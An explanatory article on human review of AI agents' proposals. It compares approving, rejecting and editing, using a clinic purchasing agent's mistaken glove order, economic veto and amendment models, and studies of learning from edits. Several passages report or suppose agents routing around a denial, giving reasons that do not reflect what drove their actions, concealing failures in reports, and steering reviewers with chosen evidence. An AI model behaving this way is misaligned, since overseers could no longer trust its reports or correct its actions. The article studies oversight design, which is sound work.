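# Human oversight by editing AI proposals instead of only approving or rejecting them

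## Approving, rejecting and editing an AI proposal

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule what the system does. One common form is review in advance, in which the system makes a proposal and a person, the reviewer, decides what happens to it before the system acts on it or sends it. The proposal may be a plan, a single action, a draft or a number. Often the reviewer can only approve the proposal as it stands or reject it, which is veto-only review. The alternative is to let the reviewer edit the proposal, so that the edited version takes effect.

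Rules and standards tend to start with the power to reject. The Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting AI models to outside software, says there should always be a person "with the ability to deny tool invocations", and that applications should show the inputs before the call is made. It does not require that the person be able to change those inputs. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), goes somewhat further for high-risk systems by requiring that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. "Override" arguably covers replacing the system's value with a different one, though the phrase does not mention editing. Some agent software already offers an edit option alongside approve and reject.

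### Agents, plans and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps and chooses the steps itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

For example, the office manager at a dental clinic might tell an AI purchasing agent to restock for the coming month. The agent can read the stock records, search suppliers' catalogues, place orders and book deliveries. It starts with a plan, a list of intended steps: count the stock, compare it with a normal month's use, look up prices, place the order and book the delivery. To place the order, it issues a tool call. A tool is software the agent can use, in this case the clinic's ordering system. A tool call is a structured request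 that names the tool and fills in its settings, known as arguments. Here the arguments are the items, quantities, supplier and budget code.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model usually only requests an operation, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement. The application can therefore hold the request, show it to the manager and wait for a decision. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers instead, and the search has usually finished by the time the application receives any record of it, so the manager usually cannot review the request first.

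Suppose the application holds this order:

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrile gloves, case of 10 boxes | 40 cases | £50 | £2,000 |
| Surface disinfectant, 1 litre | 24 bottles | £5 | £120 |
| Face masks, box of 50 | 30 boxes | £6 | £180 |
| Printer paper, box of 5 reams | 10 boxes | £20 | £200 |

The order totals £2,500. The supplier is a medical wholesaler, the budget code is for clinical supplies, and the agent proposes to book a pallet lorry for Thursday morning. The clinic uses about 40 boxes of gloves a month, but the wholesaler sells them in cases of ten. The agent did not convert boxes to cases, so it proposes to buy 40 cases, which is ten months' worth. A lesser mistake is that it put printer paper, an office expense, under the clinical code.

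Whether the manager can catch the mistake with the gloves depends on when the review happens. The plan's step "place the order" was correct. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a reviewer who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later tool call, while one who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common arrangements: approval before each consequential action, review of results afterwards, and a halt only when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. If the manager reviews the order afterwards, the wholesaler may already have loaded the lorry. Zhu and Cai call it notification rather than control when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

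Many designs therefore sort actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. In the lowest, the agent acts without pausing, for example to read a file. In the middle tier, which includes saving a draft email, the agent notifies the user, who has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel. In the top tier, which would presumably include a £2,500 order, the agent waits for the user to approve, reject or modify the action.

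The pause also has to be able to change the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of approval steps that record a click but cannot alter the action that follows. The requirement is stricter for an edit than for a veto, because the system must send the wholesaler the number the manager typed, not just block the original order.

### The reviewer's five options

Approving a proposal lets it take effect unchanged, so the clinic gets 400 boxes of gloves and the paper is charged to the wrong budget.

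Rejecting a proposal stops all of it. Whether that is sensible depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens without the proposal. Here, no order goes out, and the clinic has six working days of gloves left. The agent may also try again. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. If the reviewer only says "no", the agent could propose the same 40 cases from a different wholesaler.

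In a direct edit, the reviewer changes the proposal themselves. The manager changes the 40 to 4 and sends the order. A direct edit can change any part of the proposal in any way, so the manager could also raise the number of masks, choose another supplier or move the delivery to Friday.

An indirect edit is an instruction that the proposal's author, whether a person or an AI, carries out. The manager writes, "Gloves come in cases of ten, so order four, and put the paper on a separate order under the office code." The agent revises the order and submits it again. This saves the manager from retyping the order, and the agent may be able to adjust other entries that depend on the change. But the manager has to read the new version, because the agent may have misunderstood the instruction or altered a line that was fine.

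*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that lets users edit plans in both ways. The plan appears as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite the steps or ask for a change in a text message, and the agent starts only once the user accepts the plan. In one example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's own site officially sells it. The request was clear enough, but the agent didn't know this, and simply rejecting the plan would not have told it.

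Partial approval means approving some parts of a proposal and striking or reducing the others. For example, the manager strikes the printer paper and approves the rest of the order. Reducing the gloves from 40 cases to 4 is also partial approval, so the term overlaps with direct editing. It deserves its own name because many reviewers can remove or reduce parts of a proposal but can't add anything. A manager with only this power could remove the paper from this order but could not move it to the office budget.

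### What an edit demands of the reviewer

To use a veto well, the manager has to see that something is wrong. Forty cases of gloves will not fit in the cupboard, so the order cannot be right, and the manager can reject it without knowing what the right number is. (When the default outcome is costly there is more to weigh, since a flawed order may still beat no order. With only the paper's budget code at fault, a veto-only reviewer has to accept a small error or throw away a useful order.)

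To edit a proposal, the manager needs that same suspicion but also has to locate the fault. A cost of £2,000 for gloves might come from a wrong quantity, unit, product or price, and the total looks the same in each case. The manager also has to know the right value, which requires knowing the clinic's monthly use and the size of a case. Translators who correct machine translations, a job known as post-editing, have long separated these abilities. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) cites a list of post-editing skills with separate entries for identifying errors and applying the right correction.

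Finally, the manager has to check what else depends on the value. Suppose the wholesaler accepts no order under £1,000. With 4 cases of gloves, the total falls from £2,500 to £700, so the wholesaler rejects the order and the clinic runs out of gloves, even though the manager entered the right number. The pallet lorry is also now far too big. Post-editors face the same problem with grammar. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, describe errors that arise when an editor changes one part of a sentence and does not adjust another to match. They cite a proposal to treat such linked changes as a single action. For example, when an editor changes a noun, the gender of its adjectives may have to change too.

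Little of this knowledge is on the order form. The monthly use is in the stock records and the minimum order is in the wholesaler's terms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. This makes it harder to veto an order and harder still to edit one, because a reviewer can reject on a hunch but has to enter a specific number to edit.

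Editing can also remove the second check that approval provides. When the manager approves the agent's order, one party has drafted it and another has looked at it. But if the manager changes 40 to 4, only the manager has looked at the 4, unless the clinic requires re-approval, which is a fresh check of the changed version.

### Missed and introduced errors

Review can go wrong in two ways. A missed error was in the proposal and remains after review, as when the manager fixes the gloves but overlooks the paper's budget code. An introduced error is one that the reviewer's edit created, as with the order that fell below the wholesaler's minimum. A simpler example would be a manager who wrongly believes that disinfectant also comes by the case and cuts a correct 24 bottles to 2.

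Mihalache and Varela Salinas studied students correcting a ChatGPT translation and sorted the outcome for each passage into five categories, all of which apply to the clinic. The reviewer can correct an error (40 cases become 4), miss it (40 stays 40), or make a correct line wrong, as with the disinfectant. The reviewer can also replace one error with another, for example by cutting the gloves to 2 cases, half of what the clinic needs. The manager has then correctly identified a wrong line, but the clinic still runs short. Finally, the reviewer can change one acceptable version to another, such as by swapping the masks for an equally good brand. Koponen and Salmi call changes of this kind "preferential". They don't harm the order, but a count that treats each edit as proof of an error would be inaccurate, so researchers who score review have to decide how to handle them.

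A reviewer who can only approve or reject an order can block a good one but cannot introduce a wrong number into it. A reviewer who can also edit the order can do both. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test in which one AI model supervises another, the supervisor may once replace a pending irreversible action with an action of its own choice. Its instructions warn that two things count against it: breaking the work of an agent that was going to succeed, and letting an agent make a mistake.

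### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The manager sees a tidy order with prices and a total, assumes the system has worked out the right amount, and does not ask whether a clinic this size needs 40 cases. This can happen on the first order. The option to edit does not prevent it by itself, because a manager who believes the number has no reason to change it.

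Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people approve prompt after prompt and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By the thirtieth request of the day, the manager may be clicking just to clear the screen. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer trusts the agent, and *Let the Agent Do It?* raises this as a problem for software that uses past approvals to decide what to stop asking about. One response is to ask for approval less often and have each request cover more. Anthropic gives this as the reason for a mode in its coding product that shows the whole plan at the start for the user to review, edit and approve. This approach has the drawback that Zhu and Cai describe, because reviewing the plan would not have caught the gloves error, which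 was never in it.

### Why older trades are useful comparisons

People amended each other's requests long before AI agents existed. A pharmacist queries a dose and gets the prescription changed before dispensing it. A programmer reads a colleague's code and asks for revisions before it joins the shared program. A purchasing officer strikes a line from a requisition, and an insurer's reviewer approves ten sessions of physiotherapy where the therapist asked for twenty. As in the clinic, one person makes a proposal, another has the authority to change it, and the changed version takes effect. People in these trades have worked this way for decades and kept records, while agent software is too new to have a comparable history.

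The big difference is that, outside machine translation, the proposal has mostly come from a person, and the reviewer can ask that person what they meant. A pharmacist who sees a strange dose can phone the doctor and learn whether it was a slip or a deliberate choice for an unusual patient. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why this works between people. A human subordinate has absorbed the aims of the job through training and working life, and a manager can ask "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that no such channel is reliably available with an AI agent.

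The manager can ask the purchasing agent a question, but the answer may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions, and can produce reports that conceal failures. If the agent replies that 40 cases will cover a seasonal rise in demand, that may have been its real reason or a plausible one produced afterwards, so the manager would do better to check the stock records. A pharmacy's figures show errors caught by phoning the prescriber, but a reviewer of agent proposals should not expect to catch the same share by asking the agent.

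## Formal models of amendment and veto

The clinic's agent ordered too many gloves because it confused boxes with cases. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied a different problem, where the proposer wants something other than what the reviewer wants and writes its proposal with the review in mind. Their examples come from legislatures and referendums, where one body drafts a measure and another votes on it. Some of their results favour a reviewer who can edit, while others, less obviously, favour one who can only approve or reject.

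### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a proposer who makes one offer that voters can only accept or reject. The simplest version replaces the voters with a single reviewer and places every possible decision on a line. Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 0, the proposer's ideal is 4, and a rejection leaves the outcome at 6. Each side wants the result to be as close as possible to its own ideal, and both know all three numbers.

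Suppose the reviewer's ideal outcome is 0, the proposer's is 4, and the default if the reviewer rejects the offer is 6. The reviewer accepts any offer between −6 and 6, because it is closer to 0 than the default is. The proposer therefore offers 4, and the reviewer accepts. The proposer would have chosen 4 with no reviewer at all, so in this case the veto doesn't change the outcome. A reviewer who could edit would change the 4 to 0.

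The veto gets stronger as the default gets better for the reviewer. If the default is 3, the reviewer accepts only offers between −3 and 3, so the proposer's best option is to keep the default. Likewise, if the default is 1, the result is 1.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the biggest budget that a majority of voters will pass. The law sets the budget that applies if the vote fails. If that budget is zero, the official can in effect threaten voters with having no schools, and they pass a larger budget than most of them want. Surprisingly, a large majority can be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, because a failed vote would then do less harm. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, which based each school district's fall-back budget on its 1916 spending. These budgets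 therefore varied widely and did not depend on current spending.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinic, which needs 4 cases of gloves and gets none by default. If the manager minds a surplus as much as an equal shortage, any order of up to 8 cases is at least as good as no order. An agent that favours large orders could therefore get 8 cases approved if the manager can only approve or reject. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a similar rule holds when reviewers are unsure of their own ideal. If the default is 0 and their loss grows with the square of the distance from that ideal, they accept any proposal up to twice their expected ideal.

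### Why a reviewer might give up the power to amend

The US House of Representatives often gives up its power to amend bills, even though a reviewer who can edit a proposal can always leave it unchanged. By the late nineteenth century, the House regularly considered committees' bills under what is now called a closed rule, which bars amendments, instead of an open rule, which allows any amendment. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would restrict itself in this way.

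Their answer is that the committee knows things the House does not. An agriculture committee may have learned how farm incomes would change without a subsidy. If the House can amend the bill, it will use whatever it learns from the committee to set the subsidy it prefers. A committee that wants higher subsidies than the House does therefore has a reason to be vague and less reason to investigate.

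In a standard example, the state is a number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The proposer knows the state, but the reviewer does not. The reviewer wants the decision to equal the state, while the proposer wants it to be 0.1 higher. This difference is the proposer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wants.

Start with the open rule, under which the proposal is only a message and the reviewer can set any value. An exact and honest message cannot last. If the reviewer believed every message, a proposer who saw a state of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. A reviewer who knew this would subtract 0.1, and the proposer would then report 0.7. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the proposer reveals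 only which of several intervals contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

Suppose, then, that the proposer says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at some number c. On hearing "low", the reviewer does best to pick the middle of the lower interval, c/2. On hearing "high", they pick (1 + c)/2. When the state is exactly c, the proposer has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport states near the cut. It wants c + 0.1, so that number must lie halfway between the two decisions:

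c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The reviewer therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the state is 0.3, the proposer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices.

If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w and the decision is at the midpoint, the reviewer's average loss, measured as squared error, is w²/12. The state falls in the lower interval 30% of the time and in the upper one 70% of the time, so the overall average loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031.

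A more precise message would help the reviewer, but a bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals. The same indifference condition makes each interval wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three intervals would therefore need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the range is 1 wide. For a bias b and N intervals, the reviewer's loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

If the reviewer instead takes the informed proposal unchanged, the proposer sets the decision at the state plus 0.1. The reviewer is then always off by 0.1 and loses 0.01, about a third of the loss under free editing. The reviewer therefore loses more from vague messages than from the proposer's bias.

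The closed rule lies between these two. Suppose the default is 0.5, the reviewer's best guess without any information. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the proposer offers exactly what it wants when the state is below 0.4 or above 0.8. The reviewer can work out the state from the offer and knows the offer is 0.1 too high, but accepts because 0.5 would be worse. When the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome is the default. When it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the proposer always offers 0.9, and the reviewer, who knows only that the state is somewhere in that range, does equally well on average by accepting or rejecting. The reviewer's average loss is 0.015.

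| What the reviewer does | Average loss at a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Decides with no information from the proposer | 0.083 |
| Hears the proposer, then sets any value (open rule) | 0.031 |
| Accepts or rejects one offer, with a default of 0.5 (closed rule) | 0.015 |
| Takes the informed proposal unchanged | 0.010 |

These figures assume the proposer learns the state without effort. If investigation takes effort, the case for the closed rule can get stronger. At this bias, learning the state is worth about 0.053 to the proposer under the open rule and 0.088 under the closed rule, in the same units as the losses. Suppose the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 0.07. A proposer who expects amendments will not investigate, so the reviewer has to guess, with a loss of 0.083. If the reviewer gives up the right to amend, the proposer investigates and the reviewer's loss falls to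 0.015.

A large bias reverses the result, because the closed rule also lets the proposer pull decisions toward its own ideal. With free information and a default of 0.5, the closed rule stops benefiting the reviewer at a bias of about 0.16. Consistent with this pattern, *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found in House voting records that bills with more biased sponsors were less likely to come up under a closed rule.

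The table also suggests that the reviewer should give up the veto along with the right to amend. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached that conclusion more generally. A manager does better to hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, unless their aims differ greatly relative to the manager's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the manager worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replied that a veto can also deter the subordinate from proposing poor projects that they would otherwise have carried out. If it does, and such projects are common enough, the veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict.

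### When the work fits only one proposal

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee learns a single number that the House can apply to any policy, much as an estimate of a rival's military strength is useful to both hawks and doves. Hirsch and Shotts (2012), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, argue that much expertise applies only to a particular policy. For example, knowing how to hold down costs in a public health insurance plan is useless to someone designing a fully private market.

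In their model, a proposal has a position on the line and a quality that both sides value and can observe. The proposer spends resources to improve the quality. If the quality is transferable, a reviewer under the open rule moves the proposal to their own ideal position and keeps the improvement. The proposer gets only its share of the common benefit, so it has less reason to improve quality than under a closed rule, much as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model.

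The result reverses when the quality belongs to one particular proposal and an amendment destroys it. Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 0, the proposal is at 0.5 and losses are squared. Under an open rule, moving the proposal to 0 would reduce the reviewer's loss by 0.25, so the reviewer leaves it alone if its quality is worth more than that. Under a closed rule with a default of 0.4, rejection leaves the reviewer with a loss of 0.16, so the proposer can get the same proposal through with a quality of only 0.09. Hirsch and Shotts prove that in this case the open rule gives the proposer a stronger incentive to invest in quality, and that the reviewer never gains by giving up the right to amend.

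The clinic has both kinds of expertise. Once the agent works out the monthly use of gloves, the manager can apply the figure to any order. But a discount the agent negotiated with one wholesaler for one basket of goods is lost if the manager changes the supplier.

### Offering a menu

A proposer can also offer several options and let the reviewer pick. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies when this benefits the proposer. Here it is the reviewer who has private information about what they want, so the proposer cannot be sure which offers will pass.

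Let the default be 0 and the proposer's ideal 1, with the reviewer's ideal equally likely to be anywhere between them. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal. The proposer's best single offer is 2/3, which the reviewer accepts if their ideal is above 1/3. The reviewer rejects it a third of the time, and the outcome is then 0, the proposer's least preferred. The average loss is about 0.41 for the proposer and 0.04 for the reviewer.

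If the proposer instead lets the reviewer choose any value from 0 to 1, the reviewer always gets their ideal and loses nothing. The proposer's average loss also falls, to 0.33, because it no longer risks rejection. Kartik and colleagues prove that offering the full range is the proposer's best policy whenever higher ideals between 0 and 1 are no more likely than lower ones. Under other conditions, the best menu of values runs from some minimum up to 1, or contains only 1. The best menu widens as the proposer becomes more averse to risk, and narrows as the reviewer becomes more likely to agree with the proposer, since a veto is then less likely.

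A purchasing agent could offer the clinic's manager anything from 2 to 6 cases, or a choice of three suppliers. This gives the manager some of the benefit of editing and limits the damage from a typing mistake. But the proposer still decides which options to include. In the first example of this section, where the proposer knew the reviewer's ideal was 0, it would leave out every option below 4.

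### A laboratory test

*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that compared open and closed rules. The main sessions had 320 participants. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to two advisers but not to the decision-maker. The decision-maker earned more the closer the decision came to the number. One adviser earned most when the decision was above the number by a fixed amount, called the bias, and the other when it was below the number by the same amount. The bias was 10 in some sessions and 20 in others.

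Under the open rule, the decision-maker read both advisers' messages and chose any number. Under the closed rule, they had to choose between the first adviser's number and a default of 50, and the second adviser could only comment. A further set of sessions used the open rule with a single adviser. The decision-makers' average losses, again in squared distance, were:

| | Bias 10 | Bias 20 |
|---|---|---|
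| Open rule, two advisers | 94 | 307 |
| Closed rule, two advisers | 131 | 368 |
| Open rule, one adviser | 134 | 383 |

With two advisers, decision-makers did better when they could choose any number than under the closed rule. The evidence for this is modest, partly because each test compared only four session averages with four others. The difference at a bias of 10 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the difference at 20 missed it by more. There is clearer evidence that the closed rule shifted decisions toward the first adviser's preference, by roughly 6 or 7 points on average. It did not make decisions detectably better informed.

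For two opposed advisers with a bias of 20, a later model by Gilligan and Krehbiel predicts that decision-makers will lose much less under the closed rule (187) than under the open rule (427). In the experiment, they lost more under the closed rule (368) than under the open rule (307), which weakens the case against amendments.

The single-adviser sessions use the same setup as the worked example, but the scale runs to 100, so losses are multiplied by 10,000. At a bias of 10, the theory predicts a loss of 308, but the actual loss was 134. Advisers revealed much more than was in their interest, which Battaglini and colleagues note is common in such experiments. Taking the adviser's favourite number unchanged would have produced a loss of about 100, so free editing was still worse at this bias, but by much less than the theory predicts.

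A second adviser with the opposite bias did not significantly help the decision-makers. When the two messages conflicted, some of them seem to have ignored both and chosen 50.

The experiment did not test an important part of Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument, which is that people investigate less when they expect their proposals to be amended. The advisers were given the number, so they had nothing to investigate. Also, no session combined a closed rule with a single adviser, which is the arrangement in the worked example and the closest to a person reviewing one AI agent.

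### When an AI system fits the assumptions

All these models assume that the proposer has fixed aims and chooses the proposal in anticipation of the review. They also assume that the reviewer knows what they want once they know the facts, and makes no slips when editing.

An AI system that works for another party comes close to this. A wholesaler's sales agent that proposes orders to the clinic aims for larger orders, and it may have records of what the manager accepted before. The clinic's own agent could also have a steady bias if it has instructions never to run out of stock. Training could produce both the bias and the anticipation, depending partly on how developers train on reviewers' edits.

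An agent usually writes the justification as well as the proposal, which can give it more influence than Romer and Rosenthal's model allows. Kim and colleagues study a proposer who cannot lie but can choose which evidence the reviewer sees. Suppose the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the reviewer's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. With no evidence, the reviewer expects an ideal of 0.25 and accepts at most twice that, 0.5. Now suppose the proposer arranges a test that reveals only whether the reviewer's ideal is above −1/3. Eight times out of nine it is, and the reviewer then expects an ideal of 1/3 and accepts up to 2/3. The average result moves toward the proposer's ideal even though all the evidence is true. An editor is less exposed to this because they can enter the value they expect to want instead of accepting twice that value, but they still depend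 on the evidence to choose it.

Many agents do not anticipate edits in the way the models assume. If an agent receives the same instructions whether or not the manager has an edit button, removing the button cannot make its proposals more candid. How thoroughly it investigates depends largely on how much time and computing power its developer allows. The developer may fit the model better, because a company that expects customers to correct its system's drafts has less reason to pay for extra checks. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe the same problem for a legislative committee.

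A closed rule also requires the reviewer to keep to it. In the worked example, a reviewer who sees an offer of 0.3 can infer that the state is 0.2 and would like to change the offer to 0.2. A proposer that expects this goes back to being vague. The House has to vote to bind itself, whereas software without an edit field automatically prevents the reviewer from editing. But if the reviewer can reject the proposal with an instruction to revise it, the reviewer can edit indirectly, and the rule is no longer closed.

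Repeated proposals also weaken the proposer's position. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters vote only once, so they cannot hold out for a better offer. The clinic's manager can reject a proposal for 8 cases and wait for another, since agents tend to try again, but each round uses up some of the remaining six-day supply of gloves.

Honest mistakes are the clearest case that these models do not fit. The agent that ordered 40 cases was not biased toward a surplus or hiding what it knew. A proposer with no bias has no reason to be vague, so no information is lost by letting the reviewer edit. The low loss from accepting proposals unchanged, 0.01 in the example, also depends on the proposer always knowing the state. A single mistake of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, as much as 25 accurate proposals with a bias of 0.1. Experiments with real AI output give more direct evidence of how well people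 correct such mistakes.

The point about defaults holds whether or not the proposer is strategic. A reviewer whose ideal is 0 and whose default is 6 will knowingly approve a proposal that is off by 5, even if the proposer arrived at it by accident. Being able to edit helps such a reviewer most, provided they know that the right number is 0.

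## What a system can learn from an edit

When the manager changes 40 cases of gloves to 4, the edit fixes this month's order. It could also improve next month's if the agent or its developer treats the change as evidence of what the clinic wants. A rejection is evidence too, though usually much weaker.

### Reading a choice as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for interpreting such evidence. They were writing about robots, whose designers often cannot specify exactly what people want. In their model, the person has a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome, and the robot does not know what it is. The person chooses from a set of options and tends to pick those with higher rewards. The probability of choosing option c is

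P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the outcome that c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person prefers the better one by odds of about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and 20 to 1 when β is 3. After each choice, the robot gives more weight to the reward functions that made that choice likely.

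To use the formula, the designer has to decide what the options were and what outcome each one leads to. A person watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. If they switch it off, it stays where it is, and otherwise it finishes its path:

P(off) = exp(β × r(stop)) / [exp(β × r(stop)) + exp(β × r(continue))].

A veto has the same form, with the default outcome in place of "stop" and the proposal in place of "continue". For a correction, the person pushes the robot's arm, and the options are all the pushes they could have given:

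P(correction) = exp(β × r(corrected path)) / Σ exp(β × r(path after each possible correction)).

A push moves only one point on the path, so the robot has to work out the rest. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person wants the path through the new point that is closest to the original. A purchasing agent likewise has to work out the rest of the order when the manager changes the number of cases but leaves the pallet lorry as it was.

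### How much a veto and an edit reveal

One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a proposal has two options, so each decision provides at most 1 bit. A reviewer who picks one of 16 versions can provide up to 4 bits, since 16 is 2 to the power of 4.

A decision to approve or reject usually provides much less information than it could. Suppose the agent considers 16 versions of an order equally likely to be right and proposes one of them, and the manager rejects any version but the right one. An approval provides 4 bits but happens only one time in 16. A rejection rules out only one version, which provides 0.09 bits. The average is 0.34 bits per decision, while a manager who edits the order to the right version provides 4 bits every time.

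Mistakes make an edit less informative. If the right version has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0 and β is 3, the manager picks the right version only 57% of the time. The edit then provides about 1.3 bits of information on average.

Some learning methods also discard most of the information in an edit. Jeon and colleagues describe one they call "improvement", which considers only the original and the edited version. The system learns only that the edited version is better, which is at most 1 bit of information, however many other versions the manager could have chosen.

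An edit button can also make a rejection more informative. A manager who can only approve or reject might reject an order because of a single line. If the manager could have changed that line but rejected the order anyway, the problem is probably bigger. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who could either correct a robot's path around lava or switch the robot off. In one layout, every correction led through the lava. A robot that considered why the person had not corrected it became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only that it had been switched off. But this reasoning misled the robot when the person chose at random between correcting it and switching it off. A manager who rejects orders because the edit form is slow could mislead an agent in a similar way.

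Other kinds of feedback can teach a system more than corrections do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds in a small grid world, using a simulated teacher who made no errors. The teacher could demonstrate the best path, choose the better of two paths, correct the robot's path or stop the robot. The researchers measured what share of the possible reward functions each kind of feedback ruled out. With 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Corrections soon stopped adding much, because a corrected path always starts from the same place as the original and later corrections tend to repeat what earlier ones revealed. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most and corrections came second, ahead of demonstrations and stops.

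Corrections therefore beat stops at every budget. The gap may understate the advantage of editing, because Larian and colleagues use the "improvement" reading, in which a correction shows only that one path is better than another. They also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function uncertain. For example, if the clinic's only wholesaler always delivers the next day, the manager could edit orders for years without revealing what faster delivery is worth.

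### What an edit leaves unclear

The manager may have left a line alone because it was right or because they never read it. Suppose one line in ten is wrong, and the manager corrects every wrong line they read. If they read half the lines, about 5% of the untouched lines are still wrong. If they read only a tenth, about 9% are still wrong, barely below the original 10%. Automation bias would push both figures higher. An agent that treats all untouched text as approved will learn these missed errors as if they were correct.

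Edits also tend to stay close to the original. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people to revise 14,461 AI responses using written feedback from other people. The revisions kept most of the original words. When the researchers trained a model on them, it often returned the draft unchanged, probably because copying gets most of the words right. So they also trained on pairs that ranked a good edit above an unchanged copy.

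Effort affects what people change, too. Some of the annotators ignored the feedback and followed their own opinions, and their edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average. Other edits of the same responses, which did follow the feedback, added 33 characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting is easier than writing. Similarly, a manager who would prefer a different supplier may correct only the quantity because changing the supplier is too much work. The agent could wrongly conclude that the manager likes the supplier.

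The agent can also learn a reviewer's mistake as a preference. The β in the formula allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many edits, but not for mistaken beliefs. A manager who wrongly thinks disinfectant is ordered by the case will cut 24 bottles to 2 every month, and each edit will make the agent more confident that the clinic wants 2 bottles. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot has a wrong model of the person, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

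### Language models that learn from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system that describes the user's preferences in words. Across 200 rounds, GPT-4 summarised documents or wrote emails from notes. GPT-4 also simulated the user, editing each draft to fit a hidden preference that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages or emojis for research abstracts. After a substantial edit, the system asked GPT-4 what preference would explain the edit and saved the answer. Before writing a new draft, it looked up the preferences it had saved for similar documents.

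When the system did not learn from edits, the user had to change 48,269 tokens (words or parts of words) in the summaries and 31,103 in the emails. The best versions of the system reduced these totals to 32,974 and 8,391. With an agent given the hidden preferences from the start, the user had to change only 6,573 and 1,851 tokens, so the system still had much to learn, especially for the summaries. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning.

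If the user changed little or nothing, the system recorded its current guess about the preference as correct. This was reasonable in the experiment because the simulated user checked every draft. Three people also edited a mixed set of summaries. They left 60% of the system's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts by the agent that knew the preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply and to leave a draft alone only if it fitted those preferences, so an unchanged draft from them was also stronger evidence that the draft was right than one from a busy manager would be.

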